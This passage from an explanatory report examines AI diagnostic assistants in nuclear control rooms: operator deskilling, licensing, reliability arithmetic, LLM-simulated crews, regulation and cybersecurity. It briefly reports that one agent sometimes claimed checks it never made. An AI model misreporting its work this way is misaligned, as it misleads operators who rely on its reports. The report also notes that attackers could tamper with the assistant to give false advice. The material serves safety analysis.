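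The NRC can also approve a requalification programme developed with a systems approach to training, according to FindLaw. This approach starts from an analysis of the operator's job. If the analysts assume that the assistant is always available, the programme could leave out unaided diagnosis. The rule for advanced reactors requires training to maintain the skills needed for the plant's safety functions, according to eCFR. If the crew is expected to carry on when the assistant fails, those skills should include unaided diagnosis.

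To find out whether these measures work, plants should test how crews perform without the assistant before installing it and every year afterward. They would also need to compare the results with those of crews at similar plants that have no assistant, or they could face the same uncertainty as the Polish study. Detecting a moderate decline would take hundreds of runs, so plants would have to pool their training records.

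### Mixing good and bad advice

Bye asks whether mixing good and bad advice could prevent the passivity that leads operators to lose skills. The bad advice would come from a language model's tendency to invent things. He calls this a "wild idea" and admits that it may be too wild.

Bainbridge had already rejected a similar idea in 1983, warning that operators wouldn't trust a computer if designers artificially increased its failure rate. She also cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

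Suppose an assistant is normally right 95% of the time and the software replaces one in five of its recommendations with deliberately bad advice. Of every 100 recommendations, 20 would be planted errors and four would be real ones. The assistant would be right only 76% of the time, and operators would have good reason to ignore it. They might also mistake a real error for a planted one and fail to report the broken sensor that caused it. Separate practice questions, clearly labelled and given during quiet periods, could keep operators thinking without making the real advice less reliable.

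### AI in training simulators

The collaboration that Nuclearn and GSE Solutions announced in 2026 could help with training, but it is too early to tell whether it will build skill. According to Halldale, GSE will add tools to its simulators that summarize trainees' performance, create quizzes that adapt to each trainee, explain the plant's physics during a session, and let instructors describe a scenario in ordinary language. Halldale reports no results from trials with trainees.

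An assistant that writes scenarios and summaries mainly saves the instructor time. Trainees benefit if the instructor uses that time to prepare more varied faults or discuss the crew's decisions. They could learn less if the instructor relies on the summary and stops watching closely. A simulator's log can show that an operator opened the right valve, but may not show that a colleague had doubts and kept quiet.

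The quizzes and physics explanations could teach trainees more directly, especially if the quizzes reveal gaps in their knowledge. But answering a question correctly is different from diagnosing a changing plant, and trainees who get an explanation too soon may not work out the problem themselves. A wrong explanation could do lasting harm if nobody corrects it.

Nuclearn also plans to use simulator access and data to develop decision support for operators. The collaboration could improve training while producing an assistant that leaves operators with less practice on shift. To test this fairly, researchers would train some crews with the new tools and others without them for the same number of hours, then several months later have both groups handle unfamiliar faults with all the AI switched off.

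## What must be shown before an assistant is approved?

An assistant is easier to approve if the crew can still run the plant without it, because the applicant doesn't have to prove that the software is always right. The required proof depends on the plant's safety claim, meaning what the assistant is assumed to do in the safety analysis.

| Safety claim | Example | What the plant has to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
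| None | A diagnosis panel beside qualified instruments | Crews do no worse with the panel, even when it is wrong or silent |
| The crew performs better | The plant lowers its estimate of crew error because of the panel | The size of the improvement, and how often the panel is unavailable |
| The software performs a safety action | The software isolates a leaking steam generator by itself | The failure rate of the software and its backup together |

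Qualified instruments are instruments that the plant has shown will work in accident conditions. If the crew has them and the safety analysis doesn't rely on the assistant's panel, losing the panel should leave the crew no worse off than before it was installed. The plant must still test the panel even if it calls it advisory, because a wrong diagnosis could mislead a crew that would have managed alone.

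Claiming a benefit is much harder. Suppose the safety analysis estimates that the crew has a 2% chance of failing at a task, and the plant wants to halve that estimate because of the assistant. Demonstrating the change directly would take about 2,300 independent simulator runs with the assistant and as many without. Plants therefore have a good reason to install their first assistants without claiming any benefit. However, if a plant later cuts its crew because the assistant saves work, it is relying on the software even if the safety analysis doesn't mention it.

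### Confinement and independent protection

Bye ties his case for confining AI to the three questions the NRC uses to define risk: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. For a machine-learning controller that regulates one tank, confinement and testing show what can go wrong and how likely it is, while backup safety systems limit the consequences. The safety claim can rest on the traditional systems, so the AI doesn't have to be safe by itself. Bye credits a proposal by R. Winther for the distinction between safe AI and the safe use of AI.

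The argument works well for a tank controller, which is confined to one valve and can't switch off the emergency cooling. It works less well for an adviser, because a crew acting on bad advice could switch the cooling off. At Three Mile Island, the emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators cut it back because they had misread the plant. Protection that the crew can override is therefore not fully independent of the advice they receive.

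Designers could restrict the assistant's advice as well as its software. For example, the assistant might cover only faults in the feedwater system. A fixed rule could also block any message that recommends stopping a safety system unless separate instruments show that the procedure's conditions for stopping it are met.

Bye also argues that engineers can to some extent treat machine-learning programs as deterministic software, because they can check that the same input always gives the same output. This makes tests repeatable, but it doesn't show that the output will be right for an untested input.

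### 94% correct and one failure in a million

Bye contrasts AI that answers correctly 94% of the time with nuclear failure rates of around one in a million, but the two figures measure different things. Accuracy is the share of questions the software answers correctly, while a failure rate counts failures per year or per use. To get from one to the other, an analyst has to know how often the crew needs an answer, how often it acts on a wrong one, and what else must fail before harm results.

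Suppose that an event needing a diagnosis occurs once in ten years, the assistant is wrong 6% of the time, and the crew acts on half of the wrong answers. Independent protection then fails to contain the crew's error once in 1,000 times. The rate of harmful failures is

0.1 × 0.06 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.000003 per year

or three in a million, even though the assistant is only 94% accurate. By contrast, a controller that makes one decision a second and gets only one in a million wrong would make a mistake about every 12 days. These numbers are invented, but they show that neither figure means much until somebody states what it counts.

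The low rate depends on the protection being independent of the assistant. If 5% of the wrong answers came from a fault that also disabled the protection, such as a failed sensor that both use, the rate would be about 50 times higher. Raising the assistant's accuracy from 94% to 97% would only halve the rate. For an advisory assistant with good protection behind it, engineers may gain more by removing shared faults than by improving the model.

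### The crew and the assistant in one analysis

A plant's probabilistic risk analysis estimates how often chains of failures would lead to an accident. Human reliability analysis covers the human errors in those chains, usually by giving each task a basic error probability and adjusting it for conditions such as time pressure. Arigi and Bye (2024), in *Needs for change of human reliability analysis for new advanced reactors*, expect work inside and outside the control room to change radically in highly automated plants, so analysts will need to reconsider which tasks they include.

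Bye suggests that AI may not introduce new types of failure compared with ordinary automation, because what matters is the human's role, not how engineers built the technology. If so, methods that start from the human should still work. This seems mostly right for the crew's side of the analysis. But KAERI's agent sometimes reported a check it had never made, which a conventional procedure display wouldn't normally do, so an analyst would have to add that to the list of possible failures.

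The analyst also has to allow for dependence, because a crew that has seen a wrong diagnosis is more likely to make the same mistake. THERP, one of the oldest methods, includes a correction for dependence between people. If one person errs and the dependence is high, the second person's error probability rises from p to (1 + p)/2. Applying this to a crew and its software gives only a rough guess, but it is better than assuming they are independent.

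In this invented example, a crew working alone with correct readings chooses the wrong response 10% of the time. With high dependence, the error rate rises to 55% when the assistant is wrong, and it falls to 1% when the assistant is right. Somebody notices half of the errors in time, but only a fifth if a false reading has misled both the crew and the assistant, because the reading continues to support the wrong diagnosis.

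| Situation | Events, of 1,000 | Crew errs | Nobody notices in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A false reading misleads the assistant and usually the crew | 10 | 9.0 | 7.2 |
| The readings are right but the assistant is wrong | 40 | 22.0 | 11.0 |
| The assistant is right | 950 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 40.5 | 23.0 |

Treating the assistant and the crew as independent would give only about a ninth of the uncorrected errors in the table. Multiplying the assistant's 5% error rate by the crew's 10% and halving the result for recovery gives 2.5 per 1,000 events, rather than 23. The assistant is still useful, since the crew alone would make about 57 uncorrected errors under the same assumptions. False readings occur in only 1% of the events but cause almost a third of the remaining errors. A second sensor could prevent these errors, while a better language model given the same reading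 might not.

Analysts also count mistakes from before the event, such as a valve that maintenance workers left closed. Bye notes that many analysts are discussing whether these hidden failures will become more important, partly because engineers may use AI to design plants and so build in false assumptions. If a document tool gave a maintenance worker the wrong valve position, analysts would count that error too, even though the crew never saw it.

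### Simulating a crew with language models

Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) object in *TEAM-SimHRA* that most human reliability methods analyse one operator and one task at a time. The researchers, who also developed NuHF-Claw, used language models to simulate how conversation among a whole crew leads to a mistake.

DeepSeek-V3.2 simulated three people at Three Mile Island and three at Chernobyl, using a description of each person's knowledge, rank and likely behaviour under stress. In each round, the software added the next plant events from the historical timeline, and the three agents replied in order of rank. The Three Mile Island simulation had 15 rounds of about ten minutes each. A separate agent, also running on DeepSeek-V3.2, then scored the conversation on five measures, including how long the crew took to identify the right action and how often it suppressed a concern.

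Xiao and colleagues simulated the Three Mile Island accident 30 times and the Chernobyl accident 20 times. After they excluded runs with unreadable scores, 10 of 23 Three Mile Island runs and 10 of 19 Chernobyl runs met all their criteria for matching the real accident. In the ten matching Three Mile Island runs, the simulated crew took 134.8 minutes on average, compared with 138 in the real accident.

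This close match is much weaker evidence than it looks, because a hidden moderator kept the agents close to the historical record. If an agent found the right diagnosis too early or challenged a superior whom no one had challenged in reality, the moderator sent it a private correction before the next round. In pilot runs without the moderator, agents solved the problem substantially earlier than the real crew. Xiao and colleagues first write that interaction between the agents "alone" produced the delay, but later acknowledge that the moderator contributed.

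The precision also comes partly from the ten-minute rounds. Every valid run gave a delay between 130 and 140 minutes, a range of only one round. The plant events also followed the historical timeline, so the agents may have received the decisive clues at about the same time as the real crew.

All 42 valid runs scored 100% for suppressed concerns. This fits the accident histories, but it also suggests that the role descriptions and the moderator left little room for any other result. The share of incorrect procedure decisions ranged from 0% to 100% and accounted for every failure to match history. Xiao and colleagues blame the scoring agent. They may be right, but this was also one of the few measures that the moderator wasn't directly correcting.

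To validate the method, researchers would have to predict the behaviour of real crews before seeing it. The Halden study of 14 crews is a good example to follow, because analysts predicted the results and researchers then compared the predictions with what the crews did. A simulation of the tube rupture in that study should reproduce the spread between crews as well as their average time, and show far more crews missing the time limit when the radiation signals fail. Since a language model may have been trained on the published results, the test would need new scenarios. The researchers would also have to switch the moderator off, or fix its instructions beforehand without using the outcome.

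To evaluate an assistant, the simulation would also have to predict how wrong advice changes crews' behaviour. If agents without a moderator diagnose faults faster than people do, they may also reject bad advice more often, in which case a plant that used them for testing would underestimate how much its crews over-rely on the assistant.

### What American law requires

The NRC published its new licensing rule, Part 53, on 30 March 2026, and it took effect on 29 April. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), Part 53 is optional, and companies can still apply under the older Parts 50 and 52. An assistant in an existing American control room would therefore normally come under the older rules. One regulation on human factors in control-room design is 10 CFR 50.34(f)(2)(iii), according to the NRC's *Human Factors* page.

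For plants that do use Part 53, the human factors requirements are in section 53.730, which eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* reproduces. The design must reflect "state-of-the-art human factors engineering principles" wherever people support the plant's safety or emergency functions. The section doesn't mention AI, but several of its requirements would limit what an assistant can do:

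- The plant must directly indicate whether relief and safety valves are open or closed where they matter for safety. An assistant's inference that a valve is probably closed would not seem to meet this requirement.
- Licensed operators must be able to start a reactor shutdown immediately from where they are, so a design can't make them wait for the assistant's approval.
- The applicant must describe the roles of people and automation, and how it assigns safety functions to people, automation and the plant's physical features.
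- Engineering expertise must be available to the crew on shift for situations that the procedures and training don't cover. The rule defines this as familiarity with the plant plus a suitable degree or a professional engineer's licence, so a language model can't fill the role.

An interaction-dependent plant, which needs its operators to deal with an accident, must also support its proposed crew size with human factors analyses. If a company cites its assistant to justify a smaller crew, it would presumably have to show in those analyses that the crew can cope. The NRC must approve the staffing plan as part of the licence.

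### Guidance that isn't law

The NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) is guidance for the agency's staff on fitting a Part 53 review to a particular design. The reviewers describe the plant and how people will run it, then identify which aspects matter most for safety and are likely to make human actions difficult. They choose which parts of the applicant's human factors work to examine and which standards to apply, and combine these choices into a review plan.

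The NRC wrote this guidance because NUREG-0711, its older 12-element review guide, assumes a large light-water reactor. Some new designs may have no conventional control room or no licensed operators. A lighter review makes sense if the plant needs less from people, but it could miss problems if reviewers underestimate the assistant's influence. An assistant that diagnoses faults should get a close review wherever the crew's response matters.

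*Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026), usually called NUREG-0700, gives NRC staff detailed criteria for displays and controls. Its sections on alarms, computer-based procedures, automation and failing displays could all apply to an assistant. Revision 4, issued in January 2026, added a section on combining displays and other resources to support the crew. Its other changes of substance were minor, and it did not update the sections on procedures and automation. Reviewers will therefore have to apply criteria for conventional automation to a language model.

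On 1 May 2026, the NRC published *Autonomous Operations for Advanced Reactors*. According to Morrow and Hughes Green, it defines autonomy and considers whether higher levels of autonomy need new review guidance. The report is one of the NRC's research information letters, which are neither binding nor regulatory guidance, according to the disclaimer in an earlier letter by Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes. Idaho National Laboratory's *Human Factors Considerations for Anticipated Uses of Autonomy in Advanced Reactor Technologies*, a related survey of planned designs, leaves recommendations for new guidance to possible later reports. A company can't use either document to show that its assistant complies with the law.

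The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025) offers general guidance for plants considering AI and describes adoption as still limited to pilot projects and limited deployment. In 2024 the British, American and Canadian regulators published joint principles for developing AI systems for nuclear use, but these don't replace any country's licensing rules.

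Regulators have also practised on an invented case. According to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), an international project carried out a mock safety and security assessment of AI that monitors a plant in real time. Such an exercise can reveal where existing rules are unclear, but it doesn't approve a product.

### The EU AI Act

Unlike the international guidance, the European Union's AI Act is binding law. It requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, which include AI intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity, but this requirement doesn't apply yet. The Act doesn't list control-room assistants, so whether one counts as high-risk will depend on what it does. A tool that only searches documents probably wouldn't count, but one that the plant relies on to detect a dangerous fault might.

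If the assistant is high-risk, the Act requires a design that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. A plant could fairly easily meet these requirements on paper with a stop button and a training course. But Bye asks whether there can be "human oversight without human insight", and the experiments on wrong advice suggest that a warning about bias isn't enough. Crews rejecting bad advice in a simulator would be better evidence of real oversight. Compliance with the Act wouldn't replace a nuclear licence.

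### Updates and version control

An approval covers the version the plant tested. For a language-model assistant, that version includes the model, its instructions, the procedures it can search, its connections to plant sensors and any thresholds for raising an alarm. Changing any of these can change the assistant's advice even if the screen looks the same. If an outside company hosts the model, the plant needs a contract that forbids the company from replacing the model without notice.

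Before approving an update, the plant should examine every answer that changed from right to wrong, even if the average score improved. Suppose the old version gets 950 of 1,000 recorded events right and the new one gets 960. The new version might have corrected 30 old errors and introduced 20 new ones. If all 20 involve leaking relief valves, the update has made the assistant worse at the fault that misled the crew at Three Mile Island. The plant should also tell the crew where the assistant now behaves differently.

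Software that adjusts itself during operation, as PRO-AID does when it calibrates its parameters, is harder to control because it may have no clear moment of release. The plant could limit how far the parameters may drift and require a new review when they reach a limit. It should also keep the previous version ready so that it can return to tested software if the new version causes trouble.

### Event records

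Section 53.730 requires a programme for learning from operating experience. For this programme to cover an assistant, the plant needs to record the readings the software received, its version, the message it displayed and what the crew did next. The question alone may not be enough to reproduce an answer, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

The plant should also record when the assistant gave no warning. Otherwise engineers could study its false alarms but not the faults it missed. Once they know the true cause of each event, they can calculate how often the advice was right and how often crews followed it when it was wrong. These records might eventually replace the invented numbers in the reliability analysis above.

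### Cybersecurity

An attacker could try to change the sensor data, the procedures the assistant searches, or the model itself. Bye writes that nuclear plants have no direct link between their administrative systems and the systems that run the reactor, though there may be a weak one. The IAEA has started a research project to find vulnerabilities in AI for nuclear facilities and ways to protect against them, according to Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities*. The call for proposals closed in November 2025, so tested methods will take time.

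A one-way connection, which lets plant data out but no commands back in, is a strong protection against an attacker who wants to operate equipment through the assistant, but it doesn't protect against false advice. If the assistant runs on an outside computer and its answers appear on a screen in the control room, a harmful instruction can still affect the plant if the crew follows it. The plant therefore has to protect the content of the advice as well as the connection.

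### When the assistant is lost

A plant that claims no safety benefit from its assistant can switch it off and keep operating, provided the crew still has its instruments, procedures and skills. If the plant does claim a benefit, its safety analysis also has to account for the time when the assistant is unavailable, which is about 88 hours a year for software with 99% availability. The plant would need a limit on how long it may run without the assistant and a plan for when that limit is reached, such as bringing in another operator or reducing power.

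An assistant's overall average can hide how it performs during an accident, when its performance matters most. It is more likely to fail then if the same event cuts its power, damages its sensors or overloads it with alarms. In 2020, the NRC added guidance to NUREG-0700 on how displays should help crews detect and manage such degraded conditions, based on its study of digital failures and plant experience.

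Losing the assistant is more serious when a plant has reduced its staffing. If five operators can manage an event alone but four need the assistant, a plant with a crew of four has no fallback when the software stops. Calling in a fifth operator might take an hour, while the crews in the harder Halden scenario had 25 minutes to isolate the damaged steam generator. The plant would have to show, in a simulator with the assistant switched off, that the four people on shift can keep the reactor safe until help arrives.
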